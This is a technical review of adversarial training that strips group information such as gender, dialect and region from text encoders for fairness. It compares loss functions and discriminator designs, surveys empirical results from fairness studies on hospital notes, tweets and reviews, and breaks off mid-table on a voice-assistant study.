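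Reversed cross-entropy can lead to the same swap. Its gradient grows as *p* falls, and ln *p* has no minimum, so against a fixed discriminator the encoder's loss is lowest when the discriminator is confidently wrong. An ideal discriminator would correct itself immediately, removing this advantage, but a real one takes time to adjust, and the two networks can then oscillate. The uniform target doesn't reward the swap, because its loss is lowest at *p* = ½ and its gradient changes sign below that point, pushing *p* back up. This loss still depends on the discriminator, though. In the example with two numbers, the linear discriminator already outputs 0.5 everywhere, so the loss is at its minimum even though Z identifies the region perfectly.

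### Evidence that the gradient vanishes

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied the vanishing gradient in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. They froze a partly trained generator, trained a new discriminator against it, and measured the gradient that the generator would have received. Even in the best case, the gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps. They also proved that when a perfect discriminator exists, the gradient goes to zero as the trained discriminator approaches it.

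GAN researchers had already switched to flipped labels to avoid this problem. When Arjovsky and Bottou repeated the measurement with that loss, the gradients grew quickly and became noisier, and the resulting updates made the images worse. Something similar happens in the one-weight example, where flipped labels keep the gradient for the score close to 1, but the discriminator's weight, which multiplies it, can keep growing. Arjovsky and Bottou also prove that the updates have infinite variance if the discriminator's errors are pure random noise, but they concede that this assumption is too strong.

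Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, encountered the problem when training a large language model's middle layers to stop distinguishing harmful instructions from harmless ones. A gradient-reversal layer worked less well than repeatedly training a classifier to convergence, freezing it, and then training the layers against it. They suggest that reversal gives the smallest gradients to the representations that most need to change, because those are the easiest to classify.

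This describes reversed cross-entropy correctly, but it may not explain their result. They replaced that loss with the classifier's probability *p*, whose gradient with respect to the score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is also about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. The improvement may have come from the separate training phases.

### Measuring distance with a Wasserstein critic

Mutual information doesn't measure how far apart the groups are. When the earlier training step moved two texts from 0.5 and −0.5 to 0.446 and −0.446, the mutual information stayed at 0.693, and it would still be 0.693 at 0.001 and −0.001. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that two distributions on low-dimensional surfaces in a high-dimensional space usually have the maximum Jensen-Shannon divergence, however close the surfaces are. Similarly, if a text encoder gives every text its own vector and no text occurs in both groups, the vector identifies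 the group exactly. In practice, a discriminator with limited weights separates close groups less well, so it can still give the encoder a useful gradient.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance one group's representations must move to match the other's. In the two-text example, it falls from 1 to 0.892 after the step. To estimate it, the discriminator, now called a critic, outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability and is trained to make the groups' average scores as different as possible. The critic's slope must stay at or below 1, because otherwise the critic could double the difference just by doubling its weights. The loss has no sigmoid or logarithm to flatten the gradient when the groups are easy to separate.

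Romanov, Rumshisky and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Decomposition of Text Representation*, used this kind of loss on text. Their encoder turned each sentence into two vectors, one for meaning and one for form. In one experiment the forms were Early Modern and contemporary English, and in another they were the styles of scientific paper titles and newspaper titles. The critic minimised

average score of the first corpus − average score of the second

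using only the meaning vector, while the encoder was trained to raise the same quantity. The original Wasserstein GAN gave its critic several steps for each step of the generator, but Romanov and colleagues found that equal training was enough.

Their formula doesn't limit the critic's slope, so the loss is not a Wasserstein distance. The encoder also has the same incentive to overshoot as with reversed cross-entropy, because its loss keeps falling after the two averages have crossed. They mainly tested whether a decoder could rewrite a sentence in the other form and keep its content, which is only indirect evidence about leakage from the meaning vector.

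*Learning Disentangled Textual Representations via Statistical Measures of Similarity* (Colombo, Staerman and colleagues, 2022) compares the groups without a critic. It approximates the Wasserstein distance directly from samples of each group's representations, so no second network has to be updated as the encoder changes.

### Groups of unequal size

Cross-entropy averages over texts, so a group with few texts has little influence on it. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, average the discriminator's error within each group first and then add the two averages. If D(Z) is the discriminator's probability for South, the loss is

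average of D(Z) over northern texts + average of 1 − D(Z) over southern texts

The largest gap in acceptance rates between groups that any classifier using Z could produce is one minus the lowest achievable value of this loss. The loss therefore measures violations of demographic parity directly, whereas mutual information only gives an upper bound on them.

Madras and colleagues give an example in which 95 of 100 texts come from the larger group, here the North, and Z is one bit:

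| | Northern texts | Southern texts | Best cross-entropy output for South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit is 0 | 92 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Bit is 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |

Both outputs are below one half, so the discriminator's best guess is North for every text, and its guesses do not differ between the groups. Under the normalised loss, the best discriminator predicts South whenever the bit is 1. It does so for 40% of southern texts and 3% of northern ones, a gap of 36.8 percentage points.

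The example is a weaker objection to cross-entropy than it seems, because the encoder's gradient depends on the discriminator's probabilities, which still differ between the two values of the bit. The mutual information is 0.032, so the encoder can lower its loss by removing that difference.

The gradient of the normalised loss with respect to the score is *p*(1 − *p*), which approaches zero when the discriminator is confident. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can be hard to optimise. On census records, it gave a better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity than cross-entropy when the parity gap was small. They attribute the uneven improvement elsewhere to unstable training.

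### Giving the discriminator the task label

All the losses so far aim at demographic parity. To aim at equalized odds instead, the discriminator receives the task label Y along with Z. The best discriminator then outputs P(G|Z,Y), its loss is H(G|Z,Y), and the encoder minimises

I(G;Z|Y) = H(G|Y) − H(G|Z,Y)

This is zero when Z gives no information about the group beyond what the label gives. Every classifier that uses only Z then satisfies equalized odds.

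In the earlier counterexample, a bit matches suitability in the North and is a coin flip in the South. A discriminator without the suitability label stays at chance, with a loss of 0.693. With the label, it can identify every applicant whose bit and label disagree as a southerner, and the best achievable loss falls to 0.477. Training against this discriminator therefore pushes the encoder to remove the unfairness that the ordinary discriminator does not detect.

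Adding the label also changes the baseline. In the hiring table, with 60 suitable applicants in the North and 30 in the South, the label alone lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.647. A discriminator with a loss of 0.647 has therefore learned nothing from Z. The encoder can still keep group information that the label already implies, which is acceptable for equalized odds but may not be for privacy.

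Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, give the discriminator the classifier's output instead of Z. Training targets demographic parity if the discriminator receives only the output, and equalized odds if it also receives the true label. The paper proves that equalized odds holds if an optimal discriminator's loss is no lower than H(G|Y). The proof covers only that classifier, so another classifier trained on the same representation could still be unfair.

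They also changed the update for the classifier's weights. Let *g* be the gradient of the task loss and *h* the gradient of the discriminator's loss, both with respect to those weights. The classifier moves against

*g* − (projection of *g* onto *h*) − α*h*

where α plays the role of λ. The projection is the part of *g* that lies along *h*. Removing it prevents the task from pushing the weights in a direction that helps the discriminator. In the earlier one-weight example, the encoder kept the group information when λ was below about 0.56. With the projection, the whole task gradient disappears, leaving 0.538α, so any positive α lowers the encoder weight. With many weights, the task can still change them in directions that do not affect the discriminator's loss. The method needs the two gradients separately, so a gradient-reversal layer alone cannot implement it.

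Zhang and colleagues tested the method on census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False-negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The remaining differences between women and men were not statistically significant, and accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the false-negative rates became similar mainly because the classifier missed more high-earning men. Training was also delicate, and the models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds until α was made to grow over time.

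Madras and colleagues compared the two discriminator inputs, Z and the classifier's output, on health insurance records. They trained an encoder on one prediction task and used its representations for ten others. Training with a discriminator that received Z and the label gave the smallest violation of equalized odds on seven of the ten. An attacker predicted the patients' age group from these representations with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 78.7% when the discriminator had received only the classifier's output and the label. Always guessing the larger group was about 74% accurate.

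### Label-conditional discriminators on text

The simplest way to supply the label is to append it to Z, but a weak discriminator may not be able to use it. In the example with the bit, the region depends on whether the bit and the label agree, and a linear discriminator cannot represent agreement. Training one linear discriminator per label solves this, because among suitable applicants a bit of 0 always means South. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) describes an earlier method, CFair, that trains a separate discriminator for each label and gives the groups equal weight.

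Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, compared these designs on text and added one of their own. Their discriminator passes Z through a layer shared by all labels and a layer specific to the text's label, then adds the results. They kept the pre-trained encoders frozen and trained new layers on top. The first task was to predict the sentiment of tweets in two dialects, with 80% of one dialect's tweets happy and 80% of the other's sad. The second was to predict a person's profession, out of 28, from their biography, with four groups defined by gender and economic status.

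The table lists the fairest models that lost no more than 5% of accuracy on the development data. The fairness score is 100 minus a measure of how much true-positive rates differ between groups.

| Discriminator | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 61.2 | 81.5 | 55.5 |
| No label | 68.1 | 92.9 | 77.2 | 62.0 |
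| Label appended to Z | 67.9 | 93.7 | 77.6 | 59.9 |
| One per label | 68.3 | 95.3 | 77.6 | 65.5 |
| Shared and label-specific layers | 70.3 | 95.2 | 77.6 | 63.7 |

On tweets, the ordinary discriminator already produced most of the improvement, and the label added about two points of fairness. The new design's accuracy also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points over five runs, compared with 10 points for the ordinary discriminator. A larger discriminator without the label was less fair than the new design on both tasks, so the extra weights do not explain the gain. On biographies, the differences between the designs were small relative to the variation between runs, and separate discriminators scored highest in this comparison.

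Han and colleagues also tried giving rarer groups more weight when training the discriminator, but this did not improve the trade-off on either task. They suggest that the task classifier concentrates on the majority group within each label, so an unweighted discriminator may already detect the relevant information.

A label-conditional discriminator needs texts with both a group label and a task label. Ordinary pre-training text has no task labels, so a discriminator used at that stage can usually take only Z as input.

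## What happens when the discriminator is used during pre-training?

Pre-training takes place before anyone has chosen a task, so there is no task head. Using a discriminator at this stage is attractive because one organisation could remove the group information once and publish the encoder. Other people could then train classifiers on it without collecting group labels of their own. But keeping group information often lowers the language-modelling losses, so minimising them can conflict with removing that information. Later training may also bring back whatever was removed.

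### The objective without a task

BERT's original pre-training adds a next-sentence loss, L_next, to the masked-word loss, L_mask. For L_next, the input is a pair of passages, and the network predicts from the classification token's vector whether the second passage followed the first in the source. With a discriminator, the objective becomes

min (encoder, prediction heads) max (discriminator) [ L_mask + L_next − λ · L_disc ]

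where the prediction heads are the small output layers for the two language-modelling losses.

Suppose a hospital note contains "she said her chest hurt" and the training program masks "her". Predicting the word requires the patient's gender, so L_mask trains the encoder to carry gender from "she" to the masked position. If the discriminator receives only the classification token's final vector, the encoder can satisfy both objectives by dropping gender from that vector and keeping it in all the others. The reversed gradient still reaches the earlier layers, but the objective does not reward removing gender from vectors that the discriminator never receives.

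### Group labels for a whole corpus

The discriminator also needs a group label for each text it trains on. The books and Wikipedia articles used to pre-train BERT have no such labels. Hospital notes are unusual because each belongs to a patient whose record lists gender, ethnicity, language and insurance. Even so, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) had to drop outpatient notes from the *Hurtful Words* corpus because they could not link them to this information.

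Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, showed that the discriminator and the task head can learn from different texts. Their encoder minimises

(L_task over the texts with task labels) − λ · (L_disc over the texts with group labels)

The two sets of texts may or may not overlap. To test how many group labels are needed, the researchers trained a sentiment classifier on 100,000 tweets in two dialects and hid some of the dialect labels. With labels on 10% of the tweets, the trade-off between accuracy and the gap in true-positive rates was about the same as with labels on all of them. With labels on 1%, or 1,000 tweets, the method still narrowed the gap but reduced accuracy more. In a second experiment, on hate speech and the author's age, even 0.1% of the labels gave nearly the same result as all of them. That is about 31 tweets, hardly enough to learn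 how age affects writing, so this gap may have been easy to narrow.

Han and colleagues trained the sentiment classifier's discriminator on race labels (white or other) from a different dataset, the hate-speech tweets. The trade-off was worse than with 1% of the proper dialect labels, but better than when some of the classifier's predictions were replaced at random.

The same approach should also work in pre-training, since L_mask needs no group labels either. A developer could pre-train on billions of unlabelled words and train the discriminator on a small labelled set. However, Han and colleagues kept the pre-trained encoder fixed and trained only a three-layer network on top of it. Pre-training changes far more weights over far more steps, and a discriminator trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 texts might memorise them instead of learning what distinguishes the groups.

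### A guarantee tied to one corpus

Because the discriminator receives only Z, training can at best guarantee demographic parity, and only on texts distributed like the pre-training corpus. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every distribution.

For example, suppose an encoder gives a northern text and a southern text different vectors. If every northerner in a population submits the first text and every southerner submits the second, a classifier can accept all the northerners and none of the southerners. Only an encoder that gives every text the same vector avoids this.

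Less extreme shifts also matter. Suppose half the texts from each region in the corpus mention farming, so the encoder can keep this information without revealing the region. An employer who uses the encoder might find that 70% of northern applicants and 30% of southern applicants mention farming. A classifier that favours farming experience would then accept the two groups at rates up to 40 percentage points apart, although the encoder has not changed. To guarantee equalized odds, a developer would need task labels as well as the users' data distribution.

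### BERT on hospital notes

*Hurtful Words* reports the most direct test of the method on text. Zhang and colleagues started from SciBERT, a BERT model for scientific text, and continued its pre-training on MIMIC-III, a collection of about two million notes on 38,597 adults and 7,870 newborns in intensive care at one US hospital between 2001 and 2012.

They first measured the effect of ordinary pre-training on the notes. They gave the model templates such as "this is a 82 yo [blank] with a discharge diagnosis of htn" (hypertension, or high blood pressure) and compared the probabilities of male and female words in the blank, adjusting for how likely each word was without the diagnosis. SciBERT's probabilities differed significantly between the genders in two of eight medical topics. After training on the notes, they differed significantly in seven, usually in favour of male words. Hypertension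 is about equally common in American men and women, but men made up 56% of the patients with that label in the data, and the model learned to favour male words.

The adversarial version had two added three-layer discriminators, with λ set to 1. Both received the classification token's last-layer vector. Each BERT input contains two passages, which can come from different patients, so one discriminator predicted the gender of the first passage's patient and the other predicted the gender of the second's.

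The encoder learned to fool both discriminators. The researchers then trained an attacker, also a fully connected network, to predict gender from the finished representations:

| Attacker's result | Ordinary pre-training | With discriminators |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.917 | 0.867 |
| Precision | 0.848 | 0.843 |
| Recall | 0.752 | 0.624 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.397 | 0.472 |

AUROC is the probability that the attacker ranks a random patient of one gender above a random patient of the other. Chance is 0.5, so the discriminators removed only 12% of the attacker's advantage over chance. The cross-entropy losses show a similar result. About 56% of the patients were men, so guessing from the group shares alone gives a loss of about 0.69. Subtracting the attacker's loss from this gives a lower bound on the mutual information between gender and the representation. The bound fell from about 0.29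 to 0.21.

The remaining leakage is large enough to allow very unequal decisions. With the same gender split, the attacker's precision and recall imply that it labels one gender positive about 50 percentage points more often than the other. If a hospital used those labels to decide who received a treatment, the treatment rates for the two genders would differ by the same amount.

### The effect on 57 clinical predictions

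Clinical classifiers have no reason to predict gender, so Zhang and colleagues also measured how unequal predictions were between groups on clinical tasks. One task was to predict death in hospital. The others were to predict 28 diagnosis labels, once from all of a patient's notes and once from the first note alone. For each task, the researchers froze the encoder, trained a new classifier and tested for three gaps between groups: the differences in the rate of positive predictions (parity gap), the true-positive rate (recall gap) and the true-negative rate (specificity gap). Equalized odds requires the recall and specificity gaps to be zero.

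They repeated the experiment with discriminators for language, ethnicity and insurance. The table shows how many of the 57 tasks had a statistically significant gap before and after adding the discriminators. Where an attribute has more than two groups, each row compares one group with the group that differs from it most.

| Group | Recall gaps | Parity gaps | Specificity gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
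| Women and men | 13 → 9 | 25 → 25 | 20 → 20 |
| English speakers and others | 7 → 7 | 17 → 20 | 9 → 11 |
| White | 4 → 6 | 22 → 20 | 9 → 5* |
| Black | 5 → 7 | 18 → 24 | 9 → 6* |
| Hispanic | 7 → 6 | 18 → 17 | 16 → 7* |
| Asian | 8 → 7 | 7 → 4 | 6 → 6* |
| Other ethnicity | 10 → 11 | 8 → 6 | 5 → 7* |
| Medicare | 33 → 34 | 51 → 49 | 48 → 46 |
| Private insurance | 15 → 14 | 41 → 41 | 40 → 41 |
| Medicaid | 20 → 16 | 31 → 32 | 30 → 29 |

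(The starred counts include a correction for testing many tasks at once, and the others do not. The paper's uncorrected specificity counts for ethnicity repeat its recall counts, evidently by mistake. Its ethnicity and insurance tables also seem to have the headings for corrected and uncorrected results swapped, since the baseline figures match the opposite columns elsewhere in the paper.)

Removing group information should reduce parity gaps in particular, but their total across the ten rows was 238 both before and after. The drop from 13 to 9 recall gaps for gender is weak evidence of an improvement. At the 95% confidence level, about three of 57 tasks would show a significant gap by chance even if none existed, and a small change in either direction can move a task across the threshold. The clearest improvement was in specificity for Hispanic patients, and the clearest deterioration was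 in parity for Black patients.

The discriminators made the predictions only slightly worse. For example, AUROC for predicting death in hospital fell from 0.867 to 0.860. An employer or hospital that looked only at accuracy and at the discriminators' failure to predict gender would have concluded that the method worked.

### Why so much information remained

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their discriminators were too weak for an encoder as large as BERT, and that training a discriminator of similar size would be impractical. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the attacker that recovered gender was also an ordinary fully connected network. A discriminator can fail while the encoder is still changing, even if a new classifier of the same kind succeeds once the encoder is frozen.

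They also point out that the discriminators were applied only to the classification token. In theory this is enough for classifying whole notes, but it does nothing for tasks that use the other tokens' vectors, such as finding names in a text or answering questions about it. Even for classification, the clinical classifiers received the classification token's vectors from the last four layers, while the discriminators had received only the last of these, so three-quarters of the numbers from the encoder had never passed through a discriminator. If the attacker received the same four vectors, this could account for much of the leakage.

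The classifiers received each patient's age and three scores for illness severity in addition to the encoder's output. Medicare is the US public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, so age alone identifies most of its patients. Even removing all group information from the encoder would probably have left large gaps between Medicare patients and the rest.

Their last objection is to demographic parity as a goal, since it requires a classifier to diagnose a disease at the same rate in both genders, even if one gender has it more often. In these data, about 38% of men and 26% of women had coronary heart disease. (The paper's table swaps these figures, but only this order is consistent with the overall rate of 32.7%.) A perfect classifier would therefore have a parity gap of 12 points, and closing it would mean missing sick men or diagnosing healthy women. Zhang and colleagues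 therefore propose moving the discriminator to fine-tuning, when task labels are available and the discriminator can target other definitions of fairness.

### Pre-training on tables with invented groups

Most later work on text used the discriminator during fine-tuning. Talukdar and colleagues, for instance, added one while training RoBERTa to recognise hate speech. Examples of adversarial pre-training for text encoders from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, but *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes how speech researchers have used it to separate accent from other features.

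The closest recent experiment uses tables instead of text. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a transformer called FairTFM on 300,000 synthetic tables. A tabular foundation model takes a new table in which only some rows are labelled and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. A bank could use one to predict new customers' incomes from records of past customers whose incomes are known.

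Kenfack and colleagues had no real group labels for their synthetic tables, so for each table they picked a column at random, removed it from the inputs and treated it as the group. If the column was continuous, they divided its values into categories. A discriminator behind a gradient-reversal layer then tried to predict the group of each unlabelled row. The labelled rows include their group, which the encoder uses to identify the attribute to remove. The same trained model can therefore remove gender for one user and age for another.

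On real US census data, an attacker predicted the group from a comparable model without a discriminator with an average AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.746. With a discriminator and λ at 25, the average fell to 0.542, close to chance. The attacker was a collection of decision trees, which is a stronger test than a linear attacker. Both figures are averages over gender, race and age for one task, predicting income in Alabama.

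Across 120 census tasks, stronger removal reduced both unfairness and accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5, no removal | 77.0% | 12.1 points | 14.5 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 points | 9.8 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 6.3 points | 7.6 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 points | 7.2 points |

TabPFN 2.5 is a stronger model to begin with, so the first row makes the accuracy lost by removing group information look larger than it is. On ten of the tasks, the researchers also compared FairTFM with a model of the same design and training budget but no discriminator. With λ at 0.7, FairTFM had very similar final accuracy and smaller gaps.

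This result is much better than the one for hospital notes, and several differences might explain it. Every synthetic table came with a task label, so the encoder was already learning to make the kind of prediction users would ask for. It did not have to predict masked words, so no separate objective rewarded it for preserving group information. The discriminator, the prediction head and the attacker also all received the same vector. A developer of a text encoder could copy this last feature by giving the discriminator every vector that users will receive. Copying the invented groups would be harder, because text has no columns to choose them from.

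Kenfack and colleagues define a fair representation as one that is independent of the group given the task label, which corresponds to equalized odds. But their discriminator does not receive the task label, so its loss targets demographic parity. The equalized odds gap still fell, which can happen when the two goals do not conflict strongly.

### Does removal survive fine-tuning?

FairTFM and the clinical classifiers both used a frozen encoder. Most people who download a text encoder fine-tune it instead, which changes all its weights without a discriminator. The group information is still in the text, so the encoder can learn to extract it again if doing so helps with the new task. In the earlier example with a single encoder weight, suppose pre-training has reduced the weight to zero and the new task's gradient is a constant −0.3. Ten steps of size 0.1 then bring the weight back to 0.3.

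Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that some of the discriminator's benefit can survive further fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task with a discriminator, discarded the output layer, and then fine-tuned the encoder on a second task without a discriminator. In one experiment, both tasks were toxic tweet detection on different datasets, and the discriminator predicted whether a tweet was in African American English. They tested the final classifier on a separate collection of tweets in that dialect. They treated all of these tweets as harmless, so every flagged tweet counted as a false positive.

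| Training | Accuracy on the second task | False positives on the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Second task only | 91.5% | 21.2% |
| Second task only, with a discriminator | 91.1% | 22.5% |
| Both tasks, no discriminator | 91.3% | 21.0% |
| Both tasks, discriminator on the first | 91.2% | 18.8% |
| As above, but encoder frozen after the first task | 83.3% | 35.2% |

Using the discriminator on the first task reduced the false-positive rate by about two percentage points, and the reduction persisted after fine-tuning. Freezing the encoder made the classifier less accurate and less fair, even though it should have kept the group information from returning. Jin and colleagues suggest that a classifier on a frozen encoder has less room to learn the task and so relies more on simple, misleading patterns. Setting the vectors of words typical of the dialect to zero before the second task, a much cruder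 method, worked nearly as well as the discriminator, with a false-positive rate of 19.0%.

The benefit was less clear when the fine-tuning task differed from the pre-training task. The researchers first trained an encoder to predict occupations from biographies, with a discriminator for gender. They then fine-tuned it to identify which person a pronoun refers to, and compared its scores on sentences that match gender stereotypes with its scores on sentences that contradict them. The difference was 9.3 points with the discriminator and 10.5 without it, but only 8.0 for an encoder that was not trained on the biographies first. On hate speech, where the aim was to stop classifiers from flagging harmless mentions of groups such as Muslims, adversarial training produced unusable classifiers, and the researchers left out the results.

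The experiments also measured only the fairness of decisions. Nobody trained an attacker on the encoder after the second round of fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether the group information stayed out or returned without affecting the decisions.

### How much pre-training matters for the final decisions

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, are more pessimistic. They changed RoBERTa before fine-tuning and checked whether the resulting classifiers became fairer. One task was to predict occupation from more than 400,000 online biographies with pronouns removed. The other was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, where classifiers tend to flag harmless mentions of words such as "gay".

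One intervention subtracted the part of each word vector along directions associated with gender. This reduced the model's tendency to link occupations with "he" or "she". After fine-tuning on the biographies, however, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had originally used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Even a much stronger subtraction left the pattern of gender gaps across occupations almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.96.

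A more drastic intervention was to skip pre-training and start from random weights. Such an encoder has learned nothing about gender before fine-tuning, so it gives a useful limit on what removal during pre-training could achieve. Accuracy on the biographies fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the gaps across occupations still correlated at 0.93 with those of the pre-trained model. Fine-tuning was therefore enough to create the unfairness on this task. For toxic comments, the correlation was 0.64, and the typical bias shrank a little, but the largest biases did not.

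Steed and colleagues then used regression to compare the influence of the pre-trained model with that of the fine-tuning data. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's true-positive rate to men's, while a large reduction in the pre-trained model's bias was associated with a change of about 0.5%. But balancing the pronouns in the fine-tuning data did not remove the gaps in true-positive rates. Deleting all comments with identity terms from the Wikipedia data reduced bias only when the model had not been pre-trained. Pre-training therefore has an effect, since a pre-trained model can apply associations that are missing from the fine-tuning data.

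Steed and colleagues argue that these findings are compatible with Jin's. Jin applied the discriminator during a round of fine-tuning on labelled examples, and the method worked best when the next task was nearly the same as the one used in that round. If fine-tuning can overwrite what an encoder learned in pre-training, an extra round of careful fine-tuning can help, while changes made before any task is known, as in adversarial pre-training, are more likely to disappear. Neither paper tested adversarial pre-training directly, though, and Steed's intervention on word vectors was a weaker form of removal than a discriminator acting on the whole encoder.

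Newer evidence suggests that some effects of pre-training do last. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to forget stereotypes and found that the resulting weight changes also worked on other variants of the same model. They conclude that pre-training entrenches bias and that fine-tuning does not erase it. However, they studied stereotypes in a language model's preferences, while Steed and colleagues measured the errors of a classifier trained for a specific task. A model could keep its stereotypes through fine-tuning even if most of its classification errors came from the fine-tuning data.

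### Low leakage and fair decisions

Even if group information stayed removed after fine-tuning, the model's decisions might not be fairer. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) distinguish two properties that earlier papers often treated as one. A model has representational fairness if an attacker cannot recover the group from its representations. It has empirical fairness if its predictions are equally good for every group, which they measured by comparing true-positive rates.

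Shen and colleagues compared methods on two tasks, predicting the sentiment of tweets and predicting professions from biographies. Some methods removed group information from the representation, including one with three discriminators trained to use different evidence. Others adjusted the training data or the loss instead, until error rates were similar across groups. One method trained the model on balanced data and gave it the group label, so that it could use the label to correct for differences between the groups. Shen and colleagues also introduced their own removal method, which pulls together the representations of texts with the same task label and mixes those of texts from different groups.

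Across these methods, they found no correlation between representational and empirical fairness. Their own method had the lowest leakage, but low leakage did not predict equal true-positive rates. They had expected a closer relationship than in studies like Steed's, because they measured both properties on the same task, once all training had finished.

The finding is consistent with the proof that a group-invariant representation guarantees demographic parity. Shen and colleagues measured true-positive rates, which can differ even when acceptance rates are equal, and most of the methods left some leakage. Leakage and unequal true-positive rates can also each occur without the other. If Z contains an applicant's suitability and region as two separate numbers, an attacker can predict the region perfectly, but a classifier that uses only the first number makes no mistakes in either region.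 The earlier bit that matches suitability only in the North cannot help an attacker predict the region, but it still leads to unequal true-positive rates.

Developers of pre-trained encoders often report a third kind of measure, the strength of associations such as the one between "nurse" and "she". These scores are convenient because they need no task, but they have the same weakness. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared them with fairness in applications for 19 language models and found that the two did not necessarily correlate, even after corrections for noisy test data and mismatched measures. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that this is unsurprising because the two can be independent. Someone who downloads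 an encoder with a low leakage or association score must therefore still test the finished classifier on the people it will be used for. That test needs the group labels that removal during pre-training was supposed to make unnecessary.

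## How well has the method worked for regions, dialects and languages?

Researchers who use a discriminator to remove information about region, dialect or language usually want transfer, so they report task accuracy much more often than leakage. The changes in accuracy range from gains of a few points to a collapse. Only two of the main studies trained a new attacker to measure how much group information remained.

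### What makes regions different

Studies of gender usually have two groups, but regional studies can have dozens, and a discriminator can then have low accuracy even when the representation leaks a lot of information about the group. Suppose a discriminator has to choose among 20 equally common countries, five on each of four continents. If the representation reveals only the continent, the best possible accuracy is 20%, but the mutual information between the representation and the country is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, almost half of the maximum, ln 20.

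Regions also contribute very different amounts of text. In *UniBERT*, Avram, Lupaşcu and colleagues (2025) pre-trained encoders on Wikipedia articles in 107 languages, with 9.8 gigabytes of English and only 802 kilobytes of Swati. If a training program averages the discriminator's loss over all texts, hiding which texts are in Swati barely changes that average.

Some regional information is part of a text's meaning. *Locale-agnostic Universal Domain Classification Model in Spoken Language Understanding* (Lee, Sarikaya and Kim, 2019) gives the example of a customer who asks for a reservation at The Fox Club London. The name suggests the customer's country, but a voice assistant can't book the table without it. Dialect grammar can also carry meaning. In African American English, "he be working" means that he works regularly, so an encoder that treated it as "he is working" would lose that meaning.

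People from regions missing from the training data may also use the finished encoder. The discriminator has no output for a new region, and the encoder has learned to hide only the differences among the regions in that data. If those were Britain and the United States, the encoder might stop distinguishing "colour" from "color" but still reveal that a text is Indian through the word "lakh" (100,000).

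### Reviews from five countries

Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) report the most encouraging result for regions in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*. They trained a network to predict the ratings of Trustpilot reviews, using 10,000 reviews each from the US, the UK, Germany, Denmark and France. They kept only reviews in English, because the language would otherwise have revealed the country. Discriminators with one hidden layer predicted the reviewer's country, gender and age group, and a gradient-reversal layer reversed their gradients before passing them to the encoder.

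| Discriminators used | Rating F1 | Accuracy for country | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 53.4% | 66.9% | 65.3% |
| Country only | 40.2 | 22.1% | 66.8% | 62.2% |
| All three | 40.2 | 28.1% | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| Always guessing the largest group | – | 20.0% | 62.3% | 57.8% |

Adversarial training reduced the accuracy of predicting country almost to chance, and the ratings were no harder to predict. Removing all three attributes at once left more information about country than removing country alone. The attributes also overlap, since training against a discriminator for age alone reduced the accuracy for country to 41.0%.

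However, the accuracies come from the discriminators themselves, applied to new reviews. Li and colleagues treat this as a test of privacy, but a new attacker might have been more accurate. Testing one would have been especially useful because λ was only 0.001, far below the values in most other studies.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues pre-trained a part-of-speech tagger on general web text, then used 600 review sentences for adversarial training with discriminators for gender and age. On African American English lyrics, subtitles and tweets, which were absent from the training data, average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 77.0%. No discriminator predicted dialect, so this is evidence that the method improved performance on an unseen dialect, but not that it removed dialect information. They suggest that a similar improvement on the reviews came from reduced overfitting, which is plausible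 with so few sentences.

### A voice assistant in four countries

Lee and colleagues got a much worse result on requests to Amazon's Alexa from the US, the UK, Canada and India. Their model chose which of up to 240 services should handle each request. It combined a shared encoder with a separate encoder for each country, and a single-layer discriminator tried to predict the country from the shared encoder's output.

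| Country | Training requests | Accuracy without discriminator | Accuracy with discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 173,258 | 82.6% | 11.1% |
| UK | 85,539 | 80.1% | 80.5% |
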